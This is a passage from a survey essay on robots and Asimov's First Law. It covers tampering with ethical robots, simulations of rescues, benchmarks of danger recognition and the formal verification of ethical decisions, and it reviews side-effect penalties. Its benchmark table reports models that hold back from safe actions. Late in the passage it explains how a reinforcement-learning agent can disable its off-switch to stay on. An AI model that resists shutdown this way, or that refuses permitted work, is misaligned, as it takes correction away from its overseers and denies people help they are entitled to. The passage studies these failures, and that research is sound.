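A robot can also help by giving information. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018) describes an experiment in which a second robot, standing in for a human, had to choose between two buttons, one carrying a reward and the other a penalty. The first robot had information about which was which. If the second robot headed for the wrong button, the first waved its arms and pointed to the right one. This approach leaves the final decision with the human, although it worked here because the second robot always went where the first one pointed.

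Changing one line of code made the robot race to the reward itself. Another change to the same line made it point the human towards the penalty. Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that the risk of tampering raises serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical machines. The inaction clause makes this risk worse than a plain prohibition would, because a robot that only has to avoid collisions doesn't need to know what people want or how to influence them.

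### False alarms beside the lava

In the robot arenas, the "human" could be heading for only a few places. In *Implementing Asimov's First Law of Robotics*, Alvarez, Berge and colleagues (2017), then master's students at the University of Bergen, made it harder to predict where the human will go. Their simulation uses a 15 by 15 grid in which some tiles are lava. The human and the robot take turns moving one tile, never diagonally, and the robot can stop the human by standing in the way.

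Alvarez and colleagues defined each part of the First Law. To "injure" a human is to move into the human's tile, and to "allow harm" is to let the human move onto lava. "Inaction" means not attempting to stop the human, so on a literal reading, a robot that tries and fails has not broken the law. They don't say whether they accept that reading or how much effort should be enough. Weld and Etzioni left the same questions open when they used the word "attempt".

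The robot detects only which way the human is facing and how far away the lava is, not where the human is going. Six tiles from lava counts as low danger, and four or fewer as high danger. With one human on the grid, the robot steps in as soon as danger reaches the low level.

In one variation, Alvarez and colleagues left only two lava tiles and moved the human's goal so that the route passed close to them without crossing either. The robot still tried to block the human. This didn't violate the First Law, which doesn't prohibit stopping people from going where they want. Alvarez and colleagues point out that adding the Second Law wouldn't help. If the human ordered the robot to move aside, the robot would conclude that obeying might let the human come to harm, and would ignore the order.

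A shorter danger distance would mean fewer false alarms but more rescues that come too late. This trade-off is worse when real danger is rare. Suppose 1,000 people walk past the lava and 10 of them would fall in. A robot that recognises 9 of those 10, and wrongly suspects 5% of the others, makes about 50 needless interventions for 9 rescues. Only the rescues matter under the First Law, so a robot that followed it strictly would increase the distance until it stopped everybody. Alvarez and colleagues give the example of a robot that keeps its owners safe by never letting them leave the house.

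Alvarez and colleagues also tested the robot with two humans on a smaller grid. The robot goes first to whichever human is in greater danger, and if the danger is equal, it goes to the last one its program considers. This prevents dithering, but the order in which the program happens to list people can decide who gets saved. Winfield and colleagues left out a tie-breaking rule to avoid making this kind of choice on engineering grounds. In the run that Alvarez and colleagues illustrate, the robot fails to save the second human. They varied the starting positions and the lava many times but give no success rates.

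Rescues can also conflict with other duties. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) compares five designs for simulated agents that have an assigned task, norms to follow and victims they could rescue. The purely utilitarian agents put rescues ahead of their task and the norms. The agents that strictly followed the norms had fewer opportunities to rescue people.

### Recognising danger from images

The designers of these robots and simulations told the rescuer where the danger was. Recent work tests whether AI models can recognise danger themselves. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, generated short videos based on hospital injury reports and asked models for the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within half a second of the human raters' answer in 56% of the videos. An error of half a second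 may be harmless if the robot acts early, but may make the intervention useless if it acts late. Of the 287 videos, 193 showed no realistic injury but could look dangerous, so the benchmark also tests for false alarms.

Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, measure both kinds of error in current models. These are some of their results for tasks in which the model sees a sequence of images:

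| Model | Went ahead when it needed a precaution | Held back when it was safe to go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.4% | 42.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.0% | 26.3% |
| RoboBrain2.0-7B | 88.3% | 1.8% |
| EmbodiSafety-4B | 0.0% | 71.9% |

Cui and colleagues trained the last model, a small one, on 40,000 examples of safe decisions. The training eliminated the first error but made the second common, much as a longer danger distance would in the lava simulation. Because the precautions include refusing a task, asking a question and calling a person, a model can avoid the first error by being reluctant to act. A low rate of that error is therefore better evidence for "do not injure" than for "do not allow harm".

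Reluctance to act may be a problem for language models more generally. *OMIT the Action* (2026) tests for it with pairs of mirrored cases. In one, a friend will kill an injured deer to end its suffering only if you ask. In the other, the friend will do it unless you object. A model that recommends doing nothing in both cases shows what the paper calls omission bias, because it prefers inaction even though inaction leads to opposite outcomes. A robot controlled by such a model would be poorly suited to following the inaction clause.

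In *HomeLoop* (2026), a simulation of a robot in a house, wrongful interventions were generally more common than missed ones, but one model, Gemma, often failed to act. Gemma's success rate on household hazards was 71% in the main house and 47% in ten other homes. The residents were also simulated, in simplified form.

*Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* (2026) uses a real robot that approaches and stays nearby when somebody slumps back onto a sofa or sits down holding their leg. In a separate test, GPT-6 Astra's warnings were mistimed by about four seconds on average, long enough for many accidents to be over.

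Commercial systems mostly protect people by stopping. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes robot models that can watch a video, spot a child in danger of an electric shock, and work out the last moment to intervene. But when a person enters the robot's working area, the robot is meant to stop work, and Google DeepMind doesn't guarantee even that as a safety feature. In the model card for *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the company tells users not to rely on the model where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. Stopping can protect people from the robot's own movements but not from other dangers, such as a falling shelf.

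The small-arena experiments show that a robot can simulate its options fast enough to change course for someone else's safety, and that it can fail at two rescues when either would have been easy alone. They can't show how often a robot would save people, because that depends on how real people respond when a robot blocks their way, and the "human" in all these arenas and grids was a machine or a program.

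## Model checking a robot's ethical choices

Robot trials show only what happened in those trials. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and their colleagues proved that a robot always chooses what its stated ethics requires, given what it believes, which is a more modest guarantee than safety.

### Decisions instead of outcomes

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, write $\mathbf{B}$ for "the agent believes", and replace the usual safety requirement

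$$\Box\,\neg\text{bad} \qquad \text{with} \qquad \Box\,\mathbf{B}\,\neg\text{bad}$$

The first formula means that nothing bad ever happens, and the second means that the agent always believes nothing bad is happening. Similarly, $\Diamond\,\text{good}$ becomes $\Diamond\,\mathbf{B}\,\text{good}$. Fisher (2015) told a workshop that such a proof covers what a system "tries to do and why it decided to try".

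Dennis and her colleagues give up the stronger claim both because any model of the world is inexact and because it can contain hidden assumptions. A proof that a robot never hits anyone might depend on people walking below a certain speed, and that assumption could be so deep in the model that users, and even the modellers, don't know about it. The researchers prefer to leave the world out of the model and add any assumptions about it afterwards, as separate statements that everyone can read.

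They also compare the agent with the human pilot or operator it often replaces. In those cases, engineers already know how to test the underlying control system, so the new question is whether the agent would make the same decisions as a human operator given the same sensor readings.

### Every combination of beliefs

In *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, Dennis (2023) illustrates the method with an agent that has two rules. It stops if it believes there is an obstacle, and it follows the path if it believes there is one. Other software turns the sensor readings into these beliefs, so only four combinations can reach the agent: neither, obstacle only, path only, or both.

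The model checker gives the program one combination of beliefs and lets it run until it finishes or reaches a state the checker has already examined. The checker then returns to the point where the program received those beliefs and tries the next combination. Once it has tried them all, it has examined every decision the program can make, whatever the world is like. Here it could prove that if the agent believes there is an obstacle, the agent will try to stop.

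Even a program this small could fail if its rules were in the wrong order. In many such languages, the program runs the first rule that applies. If the programmer had put the path rule first, the robot would drive on whenever it believed there was both a path and an obstacle. The checker would find this error in the fourth combination.

The tool that Dennis and her colleagues use, AJPF, extends a model checker for Java programs. Besides beliefs, its properties can mention the agent's goals, actions and intentions. For a robot searching collapsed buildings, one such property is

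$$\mathbf{B}\,\text{found human} \rightarrow \Diamond(\mathbf{B}\,\text{is free} \lor \mathbf{I}\,\text{make free})$$

Under one property, a robot that believes it has found a trapped person must eventually either believe that the person is free or intend to free them. Because an intention is enough, the robot can satisfy this property without freeing anyone.

Ignoring how the world behaves makes the search large. Even ten yes-or-no beliefs that can change at three points in a run allow over a billion sequences.

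### A hole in a five-by-five grid

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) applied this method to the consequence engine that had steered small robots around a virtual hole a year earlier. Their tool couldn't check the original Python program, so they wrote a new version in under a week.

For each action the robot could take, the new engine adds up the severity of the predicted outcomes for humans, then keeps only the actions with the lowest total. It filters the remaining actions in the same way, using the predicted outcomes for the robot. The robot then takes the remaining action that brings it closest to its goal.

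Model checking needs a finite world, so a grid of 25 squares replaced the arena. The hole is in the centre, and the robot and two humans start in a column along one side. At each step, the robot can move to any square in a straight line, and each human has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

The model checker proved that the robot always reaches its goal. It could not prove that the humans never fall into the hole, because they sometimes do. If the hole lies between the robot and a human, the robot can't reach the human in a straight line without falling in itself.

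Dennis and colleagues therefore proved a conditional property. For the first human, $h_1$, and the robot, $r$, it is

$$\Box\big((\mathbf{B}_r\,\text{danger}(h_1) \land \mathbf{B}_r\,\text{path to}(h_1)) \rightarrow \Box\,\neg\mathbf{B}_r\,\text{in hole}(h_1)\big)$$

In words, whenever the robot believes that the first human is in danger and that it has a safe path to that human, it will never afterwards believe that the human has fallen in. (In the printed formula, the first $\Box$ covers only the part before the arrow. Read strictly, that version would apply only to runs in which the human is in danger at every step, and there are none, because the humans start out safe.)

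They also proved the same property for the second human. This surprised them, because the robot should have to leave one human at risk when both head for the hole at once. But whenever this happened, the hole was between the robot and the second human, so the robot had no path and the property held without the robot having to act.

They then exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. The first human never falls into the hole. The second falls in with probability 0.71875, even though the property that the robot always protects a human it can reach holds for that human.

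The robot's own behaviour causes much of this. It always moves first to the far corner, the safe square nearest its goal, and that puts the hole in its way. The engine looks only one action ahead, so it can't detect that an apparently harmless move will leave the robot unable to help. The property doesn't count this against the robot, although many people would say that a lifeguard who walks to the far end of the beach has allowed the drowning that follows.

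PRISM's figures also differ from the results of the trials with real robots. On the grid, the robot saves at least one human every time and both about 28% of the time, compared with 58% and 9% in the arena. Dennis and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the crude grid, where the robot can get anywhere in one step. They don't report how many states the search covered or how long it took.

### Checking the engine without a world

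They also tested the engine on its own, replacing the grid with an environment that offered four abstract actions. Each action could have any combination of four outcomes: the human falls in the hole, the robot falls in the hole, the human collides with something, and the robot collides with something. That makes 16 possible combinations for each action and 65,536 for all four actions together, and the model checker covered them all.

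Model checking proved that the engine selects an action it predicts will put the human in the hole only if it predicts the same for every other action. It also proved that the engine selects an action it predicts will put the robot in the hole only if every other action would put the robot or the human in the hole or involve the human in a collision. The robot will therefore destroy itself to spare a human even a minor collision. Dennis and colleagues recognise that this may be too strict, but their language can't yet express exceptions to the ranking.

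These results are stronger than those on the grid in one respect, since they don't depend on where anybody is standing. But they still depend on which outcomes the environment can produce. The engine adds up the scores of the outcomes for all humans. In the 2014 experiments, a fall counts 10 and a collision 4, so three collisions would count 12. An engine with these scores would let one person fall in the hole to avoid colliding with three. The proof could not have revealed this because no action in the test involved more than one human collision.

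### Aircraft in an emergency

Pilots have to follow the Rules of the Air, but people expect a pilot to break them to save a life. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, gave an unmanned aircraft a similar fallback. The aircraft's agent has ordinary plans that follow the rules, and it treats these plans as ethical by default. It starts explicit ethical reasoning only if no ordinary plan applies or if one it has tried isn't working.

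The agent then requests new plans from a separate planner. Each plan comes with a list of the ethical concerns it might violate, and each concern has a rank, with higher numbers for worse violations. The agent prefers the plan whose worst concern has the lower rank. If plans tie, it compares how many concerns each violates at that rank, and then works down through the lower ranks.

Dennis and colleagues developed three emergency scenarios with the help of a former air force navigator and a private pilot, and wrote the planner's suggestions by hand.

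| Emergency | Plans, with the ranks of the concerns each violates | What the agent chose |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes fail before take-off | Left, into runway lights (2, 1); right, towards a member of staff (3, 1); straight on, towards a manned aircraft (4) | Left |
| Another aircraft keeps approaching after the agent turns right | Left, against the rules (2); emergency landing (4, 3, 2); return to base (4) | Left, then return to base when that failed |
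| Fuel runs low with no safe landing site | Field with power lines (4, 3, 2, 1); field with people (5, 2); empty public road (4, 2) | Road |

For the second emergency, the model checker tried every order in which the plans might succeed or fail. Checking each of four properties took 21 to 25 seconds and covered 54 states. Together, the properties show that if the chosen plan violates some concern, every plan the agent hasn't yet tried violates one at least as serious.

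This is slightly weaker than always making the best choice. Suppose turning left has failed, and the agent tries an emergency landing before returning to base. The landing is worse because it violates two extra concerns, but both plans violate the concern with rank 4, so all four properties would still hold. Dennis and colleagues say that further properties of the same kind can establish that the agent always makes the most ethical choice.

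The fuller journal version, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016), proves that the agent carries out the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs". Dennis describes two other ways the group varied the search. In one, the plans had no names and the checker tried every combination of violated concerns. In the other, the plans were fixed, but the checker varied which were available and confirmed that the aircraft landed on a road only when no empty field was available.

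The ranking considers only whether a plan violates a concern, not how likely or how severe the violation is. A one-in-a-million risk of hitting somebody therefore counts as much as a near certainty, and a field with one person in it counts the same as a field with a hundred. This avoids the trade-offs of a reward function, but it could send the aircraft into a crowd when a nearby field has only one person in it.

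A proof about the ranking also can't detect a wrong ranking. The sample code for the brake failure reverses the ranks given in the text, with 4 for damaging the aircraft itself and 1 for hitting a manned aircraft. This is presumably a slip in the printed listing, because the aircraft in the scenario turned left. But an agent that used those numbers with the published definition would continue straight towards the manned aircraft, and a model checker would confirm that it had chosen the least unethical plan.

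### A verified robot controller

Bremner and colleagues verified the decision-making part of a controller that ran on a real Nao robot, whereas the grid and aircraft cases involved no physical machine. They believe this is the first formally verified ethical robot. They used Asimov's three laws because the laws are well known and simple, but say they are not a viable code of ethics.

The module's ranked comparisons start with the human's distance from danger, followed by the human's order and then the robot's own safety. Tasks count as equal on the first comparison if both keep the human beyond a set distance from danger, 1.5 metres in most of the experiments. Write $t_2 \prec_{hd} t_1$ if task 2 is better for the human than task 1, and $\mathbf{P}$ for a result that the Python program has calculated. The property for the First Law is then

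$$\Box\big(\mathbf{B}\,\text{current task}(t_1) \rightarrow \neg\mathbf{P}(t_2 \prec_{hd} t_1)\big)$$

The property for the first law is that whenever the robot has chosen task 1, task 2 would not have been better for the human. The printed formula swaps the two tasks, contradicting the explanation beside it. A model checker would have rejected that version, since the robot often chooses the safer task. Similar properties for the other two laws allow the robot to disobey an order only for the human's sake, and to put itself in more danger only for the human's sake or to obey an order.

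| Tasks to choose from | Assumptions about the comparisons | States | Time for each property |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds |
| 3 | None | Unknown | Stopped after a week |
| 3 | Consistent preferences | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |

Adding a third task made the check over 5,000 times slower, even with assumptions that reduced the search. The assumptions rule out circular preferences, in which task 1 beats task 2, task 2 beats task 3, and task 3 beats task 1. Without these assumptions, the checker quickly found a case where the module chose no task. Bremner and colleagues give informal proofs that real distances can't produce such a circle.

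It was right to check that the module always chooses a task. The three Asimov properties all begin with "if the robot has chosen this task", so a module that never chose one would satisfy them. Without this check, a robot could obey the verified First Law by doing nothing while somebody walked into danger.

Bremner and colleagues say that three tasks are enough because their planner adds three extra tasks for a rescue. In the rescue experiments, however, the module chose among five tasks, the two ordinary ones and the three extra ones. The result probably extends to five tasks, since the module compares them in pairs, but showing this requires a separate argument.

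The proof also does not cover the arithmetic. The checker tried every possible result of each comparison without running the Python code that measures the distances, so the proof would still succeed if that code confused metres with centimetres. The checker also worked on a model translated from the Python module, whereas it would have run a Java program directly. Bremner and colleagues recommend building a checker that works directly on Python.

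For assumptions that might fail after deployment, they point to a method that uses one written specification to generate both the environment for the model checker and a monitor that runs on the robot. The monitor reacts if an assumption turns out to be false, so the robot could at least detect that its proof no longer applied, as with Fulton and Platzer's cars.

### Theorem proving in deontic logic

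The other route to proof is to write the ethical code in logic and have a theorem prover derive what the robot may do. *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) proposes that robots perform only actions that can be proved permissible in a deontic logic, which has operators for what an agent ought to do. In the paper's example, two hospital robots could switch off one patient's life support to obtain organs, or withhold another's pain relief to save money. Assuming the robots meet their obligations, the prover could derive the best outcome, in which neither robot does harm, from only one of four candidate codes.

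They also sketch the First Law. With $\mathbf{O}_x$ for "$x$ ought to see to it that", their formula is

$$\forall x\,\forall y\,\forall p\,\big((\text{Robot}(x) \land \text{Human}(y)) \rightarrow (\text{Injurious}(p, y) \rightarrow \mathbf{O}_x\,\neg p)\big)$$

If a state of affairs $p$ would injure a human, every robot ought to see to it that $p$ doesn't come about. The formula doesn't specify who would cause the injury, so it covers the inaction clause as well as the robot's own actions. Taken literally, it obliges every robot to prevent every injury to a human, and it leaves "injurious" undefined. Bringsjord and colleagues say the formula needs a more expressive logic than the one in their hospital example.

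If the prover can't settle a case, the robot suspends its behaviour and asks people. Suspending is sensible for organ removal but could allow harm in an emergency. Robots will also work with people who neglect their duties, and standard deontic logic handles such cases badly. Suppose a surgeon, Jones, ought to operate, and ought to tell the patient if he is going to. If he isn't going to operate, he ought not to say that he is. Jones doesn't operate. These statements are consistent, but in standard deontic logic they imply both that Jones ought to tell the patient and that he ought not to. The inaction clause will often apply in such situations, where somebody else has already neglected a duty.

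Later work combines the two approaches. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes a logic by Priya and Rao that joins obligation and permission with temporal operators. It also describes work by Ghosh and Smith that classifies actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden and then uses model checking.

### When the belief is false

Suppose a hospital robot runs Dennis's two rules about obstacles and paths. A patient has fallen in a corridor and is lying below the beam of the robot's laser scanner. The scanner detects nothing, so the robot believes there is a path and doesn't believe there is an obstacle. It follows the path and breaks the patient's leg.

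| Property | In this run |
|---|---|
| If the robot believes there is an obstacle, it tries to stop | True, because it never believed there was one |
| The robot always believes that nothing bad is happening | True, because it believed the way was clear |
| Nothing bad ever happens | False |

The model checker had already examined the combination "path, no obstacle" and accepted the decision to drive on, so the accident doesn't show an error in the proof. If the robot has no sensor that can detect the collision, it may continue to believe that nothing is wrong.

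Dennis and colleagues would accept all of this, because they claim guarantees only about the system's decisions. A human driver with the same view of the corridor might also have hit the patient.

Their method also allows engineers to recover a statement about the world by adding assumptions:

1. If a person is in the way, the robot believes there is an obstacle.
2. If the robot believes there is an obstacle, it tries to stop.
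3. If the robot tries to stop, it stops in time.

Together, these three statements imply that the robot stops in time for anyone in its way. Model checking proves only the second. The first has to come from tests of the scanner and the third from tests of the brakes. The accident shows that the first was false, so the investigators know to examine the scanner. This is an advantage over a single large model that combines all three.

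I think the reply explains well what the proof is for, but it makes the proof a small part of any case that the robot is safe. For robots that move among people, detecting a person is often harder than deciding to avoid them, and if the scanner misses one person in 1,000, model checking won't improve that figure.

Proving properties relative to a robot's beliefs also gives designers no reason to make the robot check its surroundings. A robot with no scanner never believes there is an obstacle, so it satisfies the stopping property. The requirement $\Box\,\mathbf{B}\,\neg\text{bad}$ appears to prevent this, because the robot must believe that nothing bad happens. But Dennis and colleagues explain it as "the agent never believes that something bad happens", which is $\Box\,\neg\mathbf{B}\,\text{bad}$, and a robot that knows nothing satisfies that.

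An agent can easily treat the lack of a belief that something is wrong as a belief that nothing is wrong. The unmanned aircraft is programmed to believe that all is well whenever it doesn't believe that its brakes have failed, so if the brake sensor stops working without warning, the aircraft will believe that all is well. A designer could require a recent successful brake test before the agent may form that belief, and a model checker could then prove that the aircraft never takes off without one. Dennis lists "situational awareness", getting the information needed to start ethical reasoning, among the open questions.

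### Which properties to check

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, ask what a proof about an ethical system should establish. They reject the common answer that the system is correct by construction once the people affected have read and approved its values and priorities. Their reason is a smart home they helped build, which would not evacuate its occupants during a fire.

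The home followed the doctrine of double effect, a principle from Catholic theology. It permits an action with bad consequences only if nobody intends them, they are not the means to the good consequences, and the good outweighs the bad. The designers gave people's safety a value of 10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because it uses electricity. At night, people can't leave unless they can see, so the home should switch on the lights and start an evacuation, which has a total value of 9.

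The home would not turn on the lights. It counted one thing as a cause of another if the second would not happen without the first. Without the lights, people couldn't see to leave and wouldn't be safe. The lights were therefore a means to safety, and because they had a negative value, the doctrine ruled them out.

Every value in this example looks reasonable, and most people would probably have approved them all. The designers didn't foresee the result and couldn't agree on how to fix it. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a separate consequence of having the lights on, which would make it a side effect of the evacuation instead of a step towards it.

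They conclude that there are two broad kinds of property to check. One is that the program correctly implements its ethical theory, usually by always choosing the option that the theory ranks as least bad. The smart home would have passed this check, since it applied the doctrine exactly. The other is that the rules give the right answer in particular situations, for example that the home always evacuates in a fire, whatever the time of day or other circumstances. Checking only daytime fires would have missed the problem, because people can see without the lights during the day.

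Dennis and Fisher say that their proofs about Asimov's laws showed the robot following the chosen preferences, but did not validate those preferences. The check that an aircraft lands on a road only if there is no empty field tests the preferences themselves. Such checks need somebody who already knows the right answer. That is easy enough for a house fire, but some dilemmas may have no agreed answer to check against.

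Dennis and Fisher also consider systems that learn their users' values over time. If such a system stored what it learned as explicit rules, it could recheck itself against standard scenarios and flag any preference that seemed to conflict with ordinary ethics. This would be a version of Gordon's repeated verification in which the ethics change instead of the plan.

Recent proposals extend this kind of verification. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends stating non-negotiable rules in temporal logic and model checking whether a learned policy complies with them. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation of Risk-Based Ethical Decision Making Models* (2025) uses Petri nets, diagrams of how a system moves between conditions, to check ethical decisions based on risk, a factor the aircraft's ranking ignored. *Formal Raising* applies ethical verification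 throughout an AI's development, whereas Dennis and her colleagues mostly checked finished decision-making programs.

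## What an outcome must be compared with to count as a harm

Proving that a robot never knowingly chooses a harmful action requires a definition of harm, and most definitions compare the outcome with a baseline. Weld and Etzioni's baseline is the state of the world when the agent receives its order. The main alternative is the state the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing.

Let $s_0$ be the starting state and $s_t^{(0)}$ the state after $t$ steps in which the agent does nothing. An outcome can be compared with either state. In a static world, only the agent can change anything, so $s_t^{(0)} = s_0$ for every $t$ and the two comparisons are identical. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, accept that penalising every departure from the starting state is naive, but add that the problem is barely noticeable in classical planning, which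 assumes a static world.

### A vase on a conveyor belt

Suppose a vase on a moving belt will fall off the end and break in three steps. The vase is intact in the starting state but broken in the state reached after three steps of inaction.

If a *dont-disturb* constraint requires the vase to stay intact, a robot violates it by waiting for three steps while something else breaks the vase. Weld and Etzioni's planner would not detect this violation, because it checks only the effects of the robot's own actions, and waiting has none. Their algorithm therefore matches their definition only when nothing but the robot changes the world.

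Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, used a belt like this to test penalties for side effects, changes that the agent's task doesn't require. At each step the agent receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

where $r$ is the ordinary reward, $d$ measures how far the new state is from the baseline state $s'$, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. In the vase test, the agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt. In another test, the belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry diner, and the agent earns 50 points for reaching a certain square, which takes equally long whether or not it removes the dish. These are the results for one penalty, the discounted form of relative reachability:

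| Baseline | Vase about to break | Sushi about to be eaten |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the vase off and leaves it off | Takes the dish off the belt |
| Inaction from the start | Takes the vase off, then puts it back | Leaves the dish alone |
| Inaction at each step | Takes the vase off and leaves it off | Leaves the dish alone |

If outcomes are compared with the starting state, the agent treats a diner eating a meal as damage to prevent, because eating changes that state. Comparing them with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing causes a different problem. An agent rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it breaks keeps being penalized afterwards, because the vase would have broken without its help. Once it has received its reward, it puts the vase back on the belt to break, which Krakovna and colleagues call *offsetting*.

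*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the third baseline, *stepwise inaction*, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it off, so the agent is penalized once for moving it and not again afterwards. Putting it back would be a new action with a new penalty. Because the vase wouldn't break until later, the comparison has to project what would follow the action and what would follow doing nothing, with the agent inactive from then on in both cases.

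Doing nothing is a poor baseline when inaction is dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since a crash would have spilled it too. Following the road would be a better default, but they say such defaults are hard to define without reference to the task.

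They also tuned the weight $\beta$ separately for each test, choosing the value that scored best on a measure of good behaviour that the agent couldn't observe. The results show that a suitable weight exists, but a designer who doesn't already know what good behaviour looks like would need another way to find it.

On both belts, an object is moving towards a point where it will be destroyed, and the agent can stop this. The agent should save the vase and leave the sushi because people want vases whole and sushi eaten, and no baseline contains that information. Stepwise inaction passes the vase test only because the agent is already rewarded for the rescue. An agent with some other task would let the vase fall and receive no penalty.

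### Removing actions from a plan

Stepwise inaction compares what happens with and without one action. One can make the same comparison for any part of a finished plan. In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (2019), Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel judged whole plans by several ethical principles. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) explains that they expressed the principles as formulas and evaluated them over the plan, which reduces judging a plan to model checking.

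Some principles need no baseline. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022) gives the deontological principle for a plan with three actions:

$$\neg\text{Bad}(a_1) \land \neg\text{Bad}(a_2) \land \neg\text{Bad}(a_3)$$

A single bad action makes the plan impermissible, whatever the results. Somebody only has to say which actions are bad.

Results do matter under the do-no-harm principle. A plan may end in a bad state as long as it didn't cause that state, which is tested by removing actions from the plan and checking whether the harm still occurs. Suppose the model includes the belt's movement, and a robot takes the vase off the belt and then puts it back. The vase still breaks if both actions are removed, but survives if only the second is. Putting the vase back therefore caused the breakage. Comparing the plan only with complete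 inaction would miss this.

Removing one action at a time can fail to show that the robot caused a harm. Suppose the vase is in a cardboard box, and the robot puts two heavy crates on top, either of which alone would crush the vase. If we remove one action, the other crate still crushes the vase, so neither action seems to have caused the harm. The vase survives only if we remove both actions.

The test therefore has to consider groups of actions. A plan with $n$ actions has $2^n - 1$ such groups, which is over a million for a plan with 20 actions. Checking one group is quick, because the program only has to run the shortened plan. The test is in the complexity class co-NP, since a single group that fails the check is enough to show quickly that the plan fails. Showing that a plan passes may require checking every group. The deontological check examines each action only once. A utilitarian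 principle that required the best reachable outcome would be harder to check than either, because the program would have to search for other plans.

A test that considers every group can also attribute too much harm to a plan. Suppose a cat is trapped in a room, and a robot opens the door, walks through and shuts it again with the cat still inside. The cat could have left if the robot hadn't shut the door, so the test finds that the plan caused the cat's confinement, even though the cat's situation is the same as before the robot came.

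### Protecting options without a list of harms

The do-no-harm test can be applied only after someone has specified which facts are bad. Side-effect penalties are meant to avoid this by penalizing actions that reduce what the agent, or somebody else, could still do afterwards.

Krakovna and colleagues define $R(x;y)$ as how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$, from 0 (impossible) to 1. With discounting, a state that takes longer to reach scores lower. *Relative reachability* is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline, over the set $S$ of all states:

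$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

A simpler penalty measures only whether the agent can return to the baseline state. This penalty reaches its maximum after one irreversible action, so an agent that has broken one vase incurs no further penalty for breaking a hundred more. In a test where a box blocked the way, agents with this penalty pushed the box into a corner from which nobody could retrieve it. Agents with relative reachability took a slightly longer route that left the box movable.

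Relative reachability only partly settles how many eggs an agent should break to make an omelette. A world of only a dozen eggs, each whole or broken, has 4,096 states. Without discounting, each broken egg halves the number of states the agent can still reach. The penalty is $1 - 1/8 = 0.875$ for breaking three eggs and about 0.9998 for breaking all twelve. If the omelette needs three eggs, the first adds 0.5 to the penalty, while wasting the other nine adds only about 0.125 in total. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value, perhaps learned from human feedback, but then people are again supplying part of the description of harm.

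*Attainable utility preservation*, from Turner and colleagues, replaces reachable states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_i$, which can be random. $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent could expect if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursued $R_i$ as well as possible. With $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, the penalty is

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \big|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

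The agent then maximises $R(s,a) - \lambda\,\text{Penalty}(s,a)/\text{Scale}(s)$, where dividing by $\text{Scale}(s)$ keeps the penalty in proportion to the size of the auxiliary values. The idea is that an agent that can still pursue many goals can probably still pursue the right one once its designers have corrected its reward.

Turner and colleagues tested this in five small grid worlds. The full version, which planned nine steps ahead, behaved correctly in all five. It didn't wedge a crate in a corner, bump into a pacing person, disable its off-switch, return a rescued vase to a belt, or block a pallet on its way to a person. An ordinary learner failed the first three. Five random reward functions were enough to produce careful behaviour, without anyone telling the agent what a side effect was.

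The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses because an agent that avoids being switched off becomes more able to pursue its goals, and a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage that. The penalty also has to look ahead, since a version without this feature disabled the switch. Suppose the agent will be switched off two steps from now unless it disables the switch, and its one auxiliary goal is to stay on. With a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250 and waiting one step before disabling it is worth 249, so the penalty for disabling it now is only 1. The penalty rises to 250 if it is calculated by assuming that the agent does nothing more after either disabling the switch now or waiting one step.

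Too high a penalty weight can also make the agent useless. In these worlds, reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent lost all its other options and received $1 - \lambda$. With $\lambda$ above 1, that amount was negative, so the agent never finished the task.

The pallet test fits the First Law poorly. It counts blocking the pallet as interference, which is right if the person is waiting for a delivery. But the movements on the grid could be the same if the pallet were about to crush the person, and the penalty would still discourage the agent from blocking it.

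Both penalties consider only the agent's own abilities. As Klassen and colleagues point out, a tall robot that puts something on a high shelf can still reach it, but shorter agents can't. Their planner considers other agents. Let $H$ be a list of pairs, each consisting of a goal $G$ and an agent $i$ who can reach it at the start. If a plan $\pi$ leads from $s_0$ to the state $\delta(s_0,\pi)$, its score is the total weight of the goals it puts out of reach:

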